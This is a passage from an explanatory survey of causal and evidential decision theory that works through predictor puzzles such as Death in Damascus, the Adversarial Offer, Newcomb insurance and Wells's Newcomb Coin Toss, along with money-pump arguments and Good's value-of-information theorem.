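Buying the toss raises his chance of survival from zero to one half, so EDT recommends it for any fee d below 5. CDT never recommends it, because staying or leaving always looks better. If a is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10a and leaving is worth 10(1 − a). These add up to 10, so at least one of them is worth 5 or more, while the toss is worth only 5 − d. The man misses a gain by refusing, but the merchant makes no money from his refusal.

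Lu points out that if the man can make his choice random by deliberating, he doesn't need to buy a chance device. Ahmed's example therefore works only if Death can predict how the man will settle his own indecision. Lu doubts that this makes sense, because even a perfect simulation of the man's reasoning would stop at the same fifty-fifty balance. But Death may be able to predict the choice from something other than the man's reasoning. Levinstein and Soares imagine a mental coin whose results look random to the man but not to Death.

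*Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog that shares the name of Ahmed's example, works through the possibilities. It assumes that followers of CDT will end up undecided between the cities:

| What Death can predict | Average payoff with CDT | Average payoff with EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the man settles his indecision | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the man settles his indecision | 0 | 5 − d |
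| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, and EDT does better only in the third, Ahmed's version. Schwarz argues that in this version CDT doesn't even recommend indecision. A man who knows that his indecision will get him killed gives each city a value of 5, so he should prefer choosing either one to staying undecided. If he leans towards one city, the other looks better. If he is sure he will buy the toss, he thinks Death had to guess, so he would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. So no choice or state of indecision is stable.

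Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd. Suppose the man had to give up both arms to use the toss. If he were sure he would do so, he could reason that going straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Schwarz suggests that when every state is unstable, CDT might give no advice, or it might need a further rule. One such rule would compare how well the man can expect to do in each state, and under that rule deciding to use the toss is best.

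Lu accepts that CDT refuses the toss and defends the refusal by comparing two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper decides which way to dive by watching her muscles, so she should use the gadget. In the second, the goalkeeper is like Death. He made up his mind when she walked onto the pitch and has since closed his eyes, so Lu thinks the gadget would only give her a scar.

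An evidential decision theorist can point out that, if the record holds, kickers who use the gadget against him score half the time, while those who don't use it almost never score. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem.

### Four kinds of causal decision theory

Weatherson sorts the causal decision theorists who disagree about his coin game into four families. Their advice can differ when more than one option is ratifiable.

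To see how, suppose that a benefactor has replaced Death. She has predicted, almost certainly correctly, where the man will go, and has left gifts accordingly:

| | She predicted Damascus | She predicted Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 6 | 5 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 9 |

Both cities are now ratifiable. If he is sure he will stay, Damascus is worth 6 and Aleppo 0. If he is sure he will leave, Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 5.

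| Defenders | Rule | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Gustafsson | Follow EDT among ratifiable options | Aleppo, since 9 is more than 6 |
| Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski, Barnett | Choose the row with the larger total | Damascus, since 11 is more than 9 |
| Spencer, Fusco | Permit either | Either city |
| Joyce | Let the starting credence decide | Aleppo if he starts above 60% confident of going there, Damascus if below |

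The rule about totals is a shortcut for comparing how much the choice matters under each prediction. Staying is better by 6 if the benefactor predicted Damascus, and leaving is better by 4 if she predicted Aleppo.

The 60% in Joyce's rule is the point at which the cities are equally good. If the man starts out more than 60% confident that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo looks better, which makes him more confident of going there, which makes Aleppo look better still. Deliberation here moves him away from the balance point, so it matters where he starts, whereas with Death it moves him towards that point from either side.

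Weatherson states these rules for tables like the benefactor's. When Death is the predictor, no option is ratifiable, so a rule for choosing among ratifiable options gives no answer. Adding up the rows would still give one. Staying totals $1,000 and fleeing $998, so by this rule the man should stay. Pressing Egan's button totals −80 and not pressing totals 0, so the woman should not press it.

None of the four families would help in Levinstein and Soares's Death on Olympus. Travel to Aleppo is free again, but the man can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If he dies there, he will get to talk with the gods, which he values at $1,501. Climbing is worth $500 if Death is on the mountain and −$1 if Death is elsewhere. Either city is worth $0 if Death is there and $1,000 if Death is elsewhere.

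Both cities causally dominate Mount Olympus, so every standard version of CDT rules out climbing it. The man then dies in a city with nothing, when he could have died on the mountain with $500. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can defend the man's choice in the same way as their own.

### Can deliberation make the two theories agree?

Another response is that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT. Ellery Eells argued that whatever the predictor relies on can affect the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knew these completely, she would learn nothing more about the prediction from her choice, and EDT would also recommend taking both boxes. Philosophers call this knowledge a "metatickle", after an imagined tickle in the little finger that occurs only when the opaque box is full. Someone who felt it wouldn't need to treat her choice as evidence of what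 the box contains.

Simon Huttegger proposed a way for an agent to gain this knowledge by deliberating. As she learns about herself, the probabilities that the box is full if she takes one box and if she takes both move closer together. With the usual prizes, EDT starts to recommend two-boxing once they differ by less than 0.001, regardless of how the difference shrinks.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, shows that this reconciliation doesn't carry over easily. She assigns survival a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0, and subtracts 1 for fleeing. EDT's advice then depends on the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees and the probability that he is there if the agent stays. EDT recommends staying if the two add up to more than 0.9, and fleeing if they add up to less.

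If Death is right 99% of the time, the two probabilities start at 0.99 and 0.01, which add up to 1. Khan thinks it plausible that they would move towards each other by equal amounts until both reached 0.5. Their sum would remain 1, so EDT would recommend staying throughout. A follower of CDT would instead end up with about a 45% chance of fleeing.

The theories could still agree if the two probabilities changed by different amounts and the agent's chance of fleeing happened to reach exactly the right value when they became equal, but Khan finds this contrived.

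Huttegger's method is also limited in Newcomb's problem when the agent thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. Deliberation may then not reveal everything the predictor relied on, and her choice will still be evidence about what is in the box.

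## How a predictor can sell losing bets to a causal decision theorist

Unlike Death in the Damascus case, a trader who could predict people even moderately well might make money from a causal decision theorist, as Oesterheld and Conitzer show with their Adversarial Offer.

A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer and seller both know this.

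| Seller's forecast | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

If the buyer picks box 1, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted this and left it empty, so on average it contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. The same is true of box 2 if he picks that instead. Each box costs $1, so the seller gains an average of 25 cents per sale. A buyer who follows EDT would use the same figures and keep his dollar.

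CDT uses probabilities that don't depend on what the buyer chooses. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 and neither. They add up to 1, and each box is full unless the seller expected him to buy it:

- Probability that box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂
- Probability that box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of being full. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50 and costs $1, so according to CDT he should buy it. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that she expected him to buy box 1, a 40% chance for box 2 and a 10% chance for neither, then he thinks box 2 has a 60% chance of being full. He therefore values it at $1.80 and buys it.

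Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth 75 cents, because his purchase is evidence that she expected it. He could have foreseen this change of mind before he paid.

### How accurate the seller must be

The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time, so the scheme can work even if, as a defender of CDT might reply, nobody can predict buyers that well. A follower of CDT will buy one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose the seller does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. Let x be the prize she puts in a box she expects the buyer not to buy.

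- The buyer is sure to want a box if x/2 > $1, so x must be more than $2.
- The seller makes a profit if (1/2 − ε) × x < $1, so x must be less than $2/(1 − 2ε).

Some prizes fall between these limits whenever ε is above zero. A seller who is right 75% of the time can offer any prize between $2 and $4. At 55%, the upper limit falls to about $2.22. If she offers $2.10, the buyer values the better box at $1.05 or more and buys it. The seller pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 and keeps 5.5 cents. Her average profit per sale is always less than 2ε dollars, which is 10 cents at 55% accuracy.

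To be safe, the buyer would have to be completely unpredictable. Most people aren't, even when they play rock-paper-scissors. If the buyer is a computer program that never acts at random, anyone with its code can run it to see what it will do. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to defend CDT by saying that a predictable buyer isn't really following it, because then no program of this kind could follow CDT.

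### Tossing a coin

A coin that the seller can't predict would protect the buyer better. If the buyer tosses it to choose a box, he finds $3 half the time and makes an average profit of 50 cents.

CDT doesn't tell him to toss the coin, though. Tossing it is never better than choosing the box that looks better, and is equally good only if the two boxes look equally good. Someone who settles every tie alphabetically is also following CDT, and the seller can profit from his habit. She could also try to prevent ties by always adding a cent to box 1.

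The buyer would have a reason to toss the coin if he accepted only ratifiable acts. If he is sure he will buy box 1, he would rather buy box 2, and vice versa. If he is sure he will buy neither, both boxes are probably full, so he would rather buy one. The coin toss is therefore the only ratifiable act, and it makes him money.

The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to toss a coin. She may foresee the toss even though she can't foresee how the coin will land. The toss is then no longer ratifiable, so the buyer has no ratifiable option. But she still may not make a sale, because a buyer who thinks she probably expected a toss will think both boxes are probably empty and keep his dollar.

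Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest two ways around this. In one, the seller fills the boxes as before but watches the buyer, and removes the money if she sees him choose at random. Tossing a coin would now cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT rules it out. The buyer then faces the original problem again and buys a box at a loss. If he could choose at random in his head, she would need to detect that too, perhaps from his brain activity.

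In the other, she raises the prize to make up for his suspicion that the boxes are empty. If he is 60% confident that both are empty, he must still give the better one at least a 20% chance of being full, so he will buy it if the prize is above $5. The seller then needs to predict more accurately, because she profits from a $5 prize only if the box he picks is empty more than 80% of the time.

### Paying to avoid the offer

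Oesterheld and Conitzer make the buyer's loss certain by adding an earlier choice. Letting him return the box for a small fee wouldn't guarantee a loss, because a buyer who knew he would return it might not buy it.

The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

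He could refuse both offers and lose nothing. But he knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday, CDT treats that purchase like any other future event, so, like an outside observer, he expects it to yield 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. He pays the 20 cents because it is less than this expected loss. The seller would have earned more on average if he had refused to pay, since she makes an average of 25 cents when he buys a box.

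A follower of EDT would also pay on Monday if he knew he would switch to CDT on Tuesday. The loss therefore comes from the decision he expects to make on Tuesday, whichever theory he uses on Monday.

CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem. It recommends paying to commit to one box before the predictor scans the agent's brain, but taking both boxes afterward. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't object to this, because the scan ends the agent's influence over the opaque box. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her forecast on Sunday.

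Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, uses a similar case, where someone pays for an option that was already free. A woman can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the box he expected her not to take, or in a random box if he expected her to take the envelope. Under CDT, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more, so she knows that she will take a box and that it will probably be empty. She will therefore accept an offer to bind her to taking the envelope for a $5 fee, which leaves her with $35. She could have taken the envelope without paying and kept $40.

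The agent doesn't need to know that she will follow CDT later. In *Frustration and Delay*, she can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. A scan has already predicted which box she will eventually take, and the other box contains $1,000,000. Accepting the $1,000 has no effect on which box she takes or where the million is. But under CDT, taking at least one of the boxes now has an expected value of $500,000 or more, while the expected value of waiting takes into account that she will probably choose the box without the million. CDT therefore recommends refusing the $1,000 whenever the scan is more than 50.1% accurate.

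In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed blames such results on the idea that people deciding how to act have a special perspective from which they can ignore evidence that an observer would use. An agent who follows CDT ignores that evidence when she chooses a box, but uses it when she predicts which box she will choose later.

### Following the best policy

The buyer could avoid the certain loss by choosing a policy on Monday and following it on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this policy-CDT. It compares four policies: pay the 20 cents to cancel, buy box 1, buy box 2, or buy nothing. Buying nothing is always 20 cents better than paying to cancel, so a buyer who follows policy-CDT never pays to cancel.

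Policy-CDT doesn't help with the boxes. The seller made her forecast before Monday, so one of the boxes still looks worth at least $1.50 to the buyer, and buying it seems the best policy. The buyer now has an expected loss of 25 cents instead of a certain loss of 20 cents. The seller can also skip the Monday offer, and then policy-CDT gives the same advice as ordinary CDT.

It is also unclear when a policy should start. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT tells her to follow the best policy from Thursday, she should take one box. If she had not been offered the peppermint, she would have had no decision to make before the scan, and policy-CDT would tell her to take both boxes. A causal decision theorist might not accept that the offer of a peppermint can change how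 many boxes she should take.

Another difficulty arises if the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents. The couple share a bank account and have the same beliefs. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know how policy-CDT should apply here, since each spouse makes only one decision.

### Staying undecided

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT tells the buyer to pay on Monday. On the version of CDT he prefers, an agent may choose only ratifiable acts. Without a coin, the buyer has no ratifiable act, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer will settle his indecision, the buyer makes a profit on average, just as he would with a coin. He should refuse to pay the 20 cents, and he will do better than a follower of EDT, who buys nothing.

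If the seller can predict how the buyer will settle the choice, no decision is stable, as in Dicing with Death. Schwarz still thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box. If causal decision theory (CDT) gives no advice here, someone who expected to buy a box anyway could reasonably pay to avoid doing so, but CDT wouldn't have recommended the purchase. CDT then doesn't recommend a certain loss, but it also can't advise against an obviously bad purchase.

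Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* presents a scheme that Schwarz finds more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. That box is empty, the next one contains $100, and the third contains an invoice for $100, which she must pay if she keeps that box.

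Suppose she takes A. If she expects to keep it, then A is probably empty and B probably contains $100, so swapping looks better by $40. If she expects to swap, then A probably contains the $100 and B is probably empty, so swapping again looks better by $40. CDT therefore tells her to swap. If the predictor is never wrong, she ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while people who follow EDT keep their first box and break even.

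The causal decision theorist can't avoid the loss by being undecided about the swap, because swapping looks better either way. But her first choice between the boxes is unstable, and if the predictor can't foresee it, swapping is no longer worth $60.

Gallow defends CDT with a version of the time-slice reply. Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. The predictor gives followers of CDT worse boxes, because anyone he expects to swap will find the bill in the first box they take.

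### Judging each box by its worst case

The buyer may not have enough evidence to settle on one probability for each box. He could instead consider several sets of probabilities, including one that gives box 1 only a 25% chance of being full and another that does the same for box 2. If he judges each option by whichever set makes it look worst, each box has an expected loss of 25 cents and he buys nothing. Since he knows on Monday that he won't buy a box, he also refuses to pay the 20 cents.

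Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent following this rule still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT advises. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better under every set of probabilities, so its worst case is also better.

The seller could respond by offering a larger prize. If the buyer's most pessimistic estimate is that each box has a 40% chance of being full, even a $3 prize will make him buy, because he values the box at $1.20 or more. If his most pessimistic estimate is 25%, she would have to offer more than $4, and at 75% accuracy she would lose money. The rule therefore protects him only if his most pessimistic estimate is no higher than the true chance that the box he buys is full.

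Solomon offers risk aversion as a defence in unstable cases, but it would protect the buyer less reliably. A mildly risk-averse buyer who refuses a $3 prize may accept one of $3.90, and the seller would still make a profit.

A buyer who judges options by their worst case refuses to buy either box, but he would let an unpredictable coin choose between them, because the toss gives him at least a 50% chance of $3 under every set of probabilities. An expected-utility maximizer always likes at least one of two options as much as a random mixture of them. The buyer therefore violates the independence condition, and Gustafsson's money pumps suggest that another trader could exploit him.

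### Demski's bets before and during the choice

A bookmaker can also profit from the difference between causal and evidential expectations without predicting anything. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* illustrates this with Death in Damascus. The man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. As he chooses where to go, a bookmaker offers him a bet in which he gives up 1 unit of utility and receives 3 if he survives. Using CDT, he calculates a 50% chance of surviving and an expected gain of 0.5, so he takes the bet.

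Once he has chosen a city, he treats his choice as evidence and expects to die. The bookmaker then offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives. He accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 overall whether he lives or dies. He could foresee this, but he still takes the first bet because the bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not he does.

Demski later replaced this argument with a more general one, in which the bookmaker sells the man a bet before he chooses and buys it back while he is choosing. Suppose survival is worth 10 to the man, death is worth 0, and Death's predictions are never wrong. The man is equally likely to stay or leave. The bookmaker offers him a ticket that pays him 5 if he stays and dies, costs him 5 if he stays and survives, and is void if he leaves.

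Before choosing, the man knows that if he stays he will die. There is a 50% chance that he will stay, so the ticket is worth 2.5 and he buys it for 2. While he is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for 1. If he considers leaving, the ticket is void. If he considers staying, under CDT he has an even chance of surviving, so the ticket is worth nothing on average. He therefore sells it whatever he decides, and is certain to lose 1.

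The man sells the ticket whichever city he chooses, and he could have known this before he bought it. This is a reply to the objection that he learns something when he makes his choice, and so has a good reason to change his mind about the ticket.

He would avoid the loss by following a policy he had chosen in advance, because buying the ticket and selling it back is always worse than not buying it. He would also avoid the loss if he chose in a way Death couldn't predict. Staying would then give him an even chance of surviving, so the ticket would never be worth anything to him.

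The argument also works only for acts that the agent thinks he might choose. Someone who is certain to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem won't pay for a ticket that is void unless he takes only one box. If there is only a small chance that he will take one box, the bookmaker can make only a small profit. And if he would take one box only by accident, he might still be holding the ticket when that happened, and it could pay off.

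### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed devised a problem called Newcomb insurance to test the main argument for two-boxing, that one-boxers could have done better whatever the predictor expected. The clear box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent knows from the start that after choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

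| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, followers of both CDT and EDT will later bet on "right". Knowing this, a follower of CDT takes one box if she thinks the predictor expected that, and both boxes otherwise. But whichever she does, she would have earned $50 more by making the other box choice and betting "wrong", whatever the predictor predicted.

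A follower of EDT takes one box and bets "right", so she also misses out on $50. Ahmed argues that if this objection doesn't refute CDT here, it shouldn't refute EDT in Newcomb's problem. An adversary wouldn't get rich from the scheme, because the agent usually gains $125 or $25.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, gives a version of the time-slice reply, that the agent chooses between boxes and later between bets, but never between the four plans. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a one-boxer could have taken the extra $1,000 with a single choice.

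Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance by ordinary means. Neal thinks an ordinary Newcomb problem is possible, because a predictor could sort people into categories and look at what similar people chose in the past. But this method won't work for someone whose reasoning keeps changing her choice.

Suppose the agent uses CDT to choose a whole plan. She rules out both plans that bet on "right", since each has a better alternative. Let p be her probability that the predictor expected one box. Taking one box and betting "wrong" pays a certain $75, while taking both and betting "wrong" has an expected payoff of $200p − $25. These are equal when p is 1/2. As with the man in Damascus, leaning toward either plan shifts p in favor of the other, which moves her back toward 1/2.

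Neal imagines that the causal decision theorist presses a button to record her current choice, and that a clock makes the choice final at a moment she can't foresee. She keeps changing her mind, so her final choice is effectively random. If nothing the predictor knows helps him foresee it, then at p = 1/2 she must think he has only a 50% chance of being right, which contradicts the assumption that he is right more than 75% of the time.

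Only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could predict when she would press the button. Neal argues that such a simulation would be conscious, so she couldn't tell whether she was real or simulated. Her choice might then cause the prediction. Under CDT, as under EDT, she would then take one box and bet "right", which pays about $125.

This reply is less convincing for an agent who chooses her boxes knowing that she will bet on "right". In that case, leaning toward one box makes it look even better, just as leaning toward Aleppo did in the benefactor example. Neal acknowledges that her choice seems stable, but doubts that a careful person would let her first impression decide it.

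Neal suggests that similar reasoning might show that the Adversarial Offer is impossible too, but leaves the question open. The buyer's indecision would have to remove every pattern the seller could use, since she can profit from any accuracy above 50%. Indecision also wouldn't protect a buyer who acts on his first impression or settles ties alphabetically. Neal answers that forbidding people to randomize, even through their own indecision, amounts to forbidding them to use CDT.

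## Why evidential decision theorists pay to avoid information

Followers of EDT refuse the Adversarial Offer, but in some problems they will pay not to learn a relevant fact they could have learned for free. Someone who can reveal the fact may therefore be able to charge them for keeping quiet.

### Good's theorem

Paying to avoid information is surprising because the statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow summarize his advice as "look before you leap" whenever looking is free. To count as free, looking must take no money or time, cause no missed opportunities, and not affect anything that the success of the agent's options depends on.

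Their example is an even-money bet of $1 on a horse, Red Rum, with a tipster who offers his forecast for free. Suppose the bettor thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and that the horse has an 80% chance of winning if he forecasts a win and a 30% chance if he forecasts a loss. The horse's overall chance is 55%, so betting without the tip is worth $0.55 − $0.45 = $0.10. If she listens first, she will bet only if he forecasts a win. The bet is then worth $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60, and she makes it half the time, so listening is worth $0.30.

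The general proof compares two sums. Let E₁, E₂, … be the things the agent might learn, and let EU(A | Eₖ) be the expected utility of act A after she learns Eₖ.

- Decide now: the largest value, over all acts A, of Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(A | Eₖ)
- Look first: Σ P(Eₖ) × (the largest value of EU(A | Eₖ) over all acts A)

An agent who looks first can pick the best act for each possible finding instead of one act for all of them, so her expected utility is never lower than if she decides now. If the same act is best whatever she finds, her expected utility is the same either way. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, uses the theorem to explain why informed decisions are better than uninformed ones, by showing that anyone with coherent beliefs has to expect them to be.

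The proof gives each finding the same probability in both sums, and under EDT this step can fail. According to Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, EDT would need each finding to be as likely given that the agent looks as it is given that she chooses any particular act without looking. This condition fails in Newcomb's problem if she can look inside the opaque box before choosing. The box is probably full given that she takes it alone without looking, but probably empty given that she looks, because she will then take both boxes. The two sums therefore use different probabilities, and looking can have lower expected utility than not looking. Pruss (2026) applies Good's theorem with EDT only after assuming that the case isn't a Newcomb problem.

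### Paying not to look in the box

Wells calls this version of Newcomb's problem Viewcomb. The agent may look in the opaque box for free but has to pay to choose without looking. The predictor is right 90% of the time and has forecast only whether she will take one box or two.

If the agent follows EDT and doesn't look, she takes one box and expects $900,000. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because doing so gets her $1,000 more either way. But taking both is evidence that the predictor expected it and left the opaque box empty, so she expects only $101,000 if she looks. She would therefore pay up to the difference, $799,000, to avoid looking.

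Wells doesn't think this refutes EDT, since its followers still end up richer than followers of CDT, who take both boxes and average $101,000. Even after paying a fee of $500,000, a follower of EDT averages $400,000. (Someone who looked and still took only the opaque box, as functional decision theory recommends, would do better than either.)

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, traces the problem to the way conditional probabilities change with new evidence. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, so she gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full. Conditional on her taking one box, the chance is 90%. After she looks, this conditional probability will be either 100% or zero, and she considers each equally likely. She can therefore predict that looking will lower it, on average, from 90% to 50%. Her unconditional probability that the box is full, which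 CDT uses, starts at 50% and still averages 50% after she looks.

Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that evidence alone will reverse her preferences. If a friend with the same beliefs and desires had seen more evidence and could only advise her what to do, she should follow the advice. Her future self, who will also have seen more evidence, is in the same position as that friend. A one-boxer can reply, as before, that people who follow this advice usually find the opaque box empty.

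Arntzenius also suspects that foreseeable reversals of preference expose an agent to money pumps. A customer with a standing order for orange juice might pay 10 cents today to have coffee the day after tomorrow, knowing that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change back. A merchant could take both payments and bring her the juice she had already ordered. Arntzenius admits that a customer who foresees this can refuse the first change. In Wells's next problem, however, the agent pays because of foresight.

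### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells starts from his earlier example, in which a fair coin puts a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice in a box that the agent can take for free or buy for $3,000. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a predictor then forecasts whether she will buy the box and sets a light as follows:

| | Predictor expected her to take it for free | Predictor expected her to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the check | On | On or off at random |
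| Box holds the invoice | On or off at random | Off |

She may look at the light before deciding about the box. If she would rather decide without looking, she has to pay $2,000.

Before anyone looks, EDT and CDT agree that taking the box for free is worth $1,000 and buying it is worth −$2,000. Wells compares Eva, who follows EDT, with Casey, who follows CDT. Both know which theory they will use later, and both initially think the predictor is never wrong.

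Suppose Eva looks and the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and the light could then be on only if the box held the check. Buying therefore gives her $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that. The light would then always be on if the box held the check and be on half the time if it held the invoice, so the chance of a check is two in three. Taking the box for free is therefore worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667.

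If the light is off, taking the box for free would mean that it certainly held the invoice, while buying it would mean a one-in-three chance that it held the check.

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So Eva will buy the box whether the light is on or off. Before seeing the light, she knows this and thinks buying is a mistake that will cost her $3,000. If she pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, she will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000. If she looks, she will average −$2,000. She therefore pays, and would have paid anything up to $3,000.

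Casey has no reason to pay, because buying the box leaves her $3,000 poorer than taking it for free, whatever is in it. She will therefore take it for free whether the light is on or off, and she averages $1,000.

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. At 99% accuracy, buying is still better for Eva by about $200 after either signal. With these payoffs, the scheme stops working below about 96.8% accuracy, but a lower purchase price would allow a less accurate predictor. If the box cost $1,000, 75% accuracy would be enough, though Eva would then pay no more than $1,000 to avoid the light.

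Eva gains $4,000 when the box holds the check and loses $6,000 when it holds the invoice. In both cases she has $2,000 less than Casey, who took the same box. A fair coin decides what the box holds, so Eva can't complain that Casey had better opportunities. Wells suggests that causal decision theorists can now answer the old taunt "why ain'cha rich?" with "why ya poor?"

A defender of EDT might say that Eva does worse than Casey because she can't commit herself. If she could give someone written instructions to take the box for free whatever the light showed, then according to EDT she should, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells replies that Casey can't commit herself either, so this can't explain the difference. The same reply works against a defender of CDT who blames the inability to commit in Oesterheld and Conitzer's two-stage scheme, where followers of EDT can't commit themselves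 either but pay nothing.

Wells finds it more worrying that, by EDT's standards, Eva should make sure she follows CDT in this game if she can. Avoiding one's own theory can be sensible for someone who expects to lose information or to start wanting different things, but Eva expects neither.

### Are Eva and Casey in the same position?

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed argues that Wells's story could describe four different decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also gives his own case in which followers of CDT end up poorer despite having the same opportunities.

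Ahmed's complaint about the comparison, as Weatherson explains it, is that Eva and Casey have different evidence when they decide whether to pay the fee. Eva knows that she will use EDT after seeing the light, while Casey knows that she will use CDT, and this affects whether the fee is worth paying. Casey would pay too if she expected to convert to EDT before the second choice, and Eva would keep her $2,000 if she expected to convert to CDT.

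Weatherson doubts that this is a fair criticism, because one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT thinks her opaque box is probably full, while a follower of CDT thinks hers is probably empty. If such differences make it unfair to compare their winnings, then one-boxers can't cite their greater wealth in Newcomb's problem as support for EDT either. The criticism doesn't apply to his own coin game, with the announcements "Up" and "Down", because players who see tails have the same beliefs whichever theory they follow.

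Ahmed's point shows that if Eva makes a mistake, it is her later decision to buy the box, since paying the fee is reasonable for anyone who expects to buy it. The causal buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday is in the same position. Defenders of EDT can also use the time-slice reply, if they are willing to give up money-pump arguments.

### Betting on the Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius had already tried to find a problem in which EDT's followers do worse. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, Mary has to make one of two bets:

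| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Just before she bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win. If it says she will win, she expects $2 from a bet on the Red Sox and $1 from a bet on the Yankees. If it says she will lose, she expects to lose $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. Following EDT, she bets on the Red Sox in either case. Over the series she averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game.

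According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT would stick with her 90% confidence in the Yankees, since her bet can't affect the game. She would always bet on them and average 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per bet.

In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets.

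The second objection is that once Mary knows she will win, her record over the whole series is no longer the relevant evidence for her choice. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and those who bet on the Yankees make $1. Red Sox bettors also do better among people who have heard that they will lose.

*Why ain'cha rich?*, by Schwarz, grants that Mary doesn't foreseeably do worse in this sense, but objects that the test already assumes EDT, much as Wells said of comparing expected returns in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz would compare only people who face the same facts outside their control, such as the same contents of the opaque box. He admits that this favours CDT just as the other test favours EDT.

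Wells rejects EDT but sides with Ahmed and Price here. Before the predictor speaks, Mary expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. Afterward EDT does recommend them, but by then she expects them to do better. Arntzenius's argument works only if EDT recommends the bets while she still expects them to do worse.

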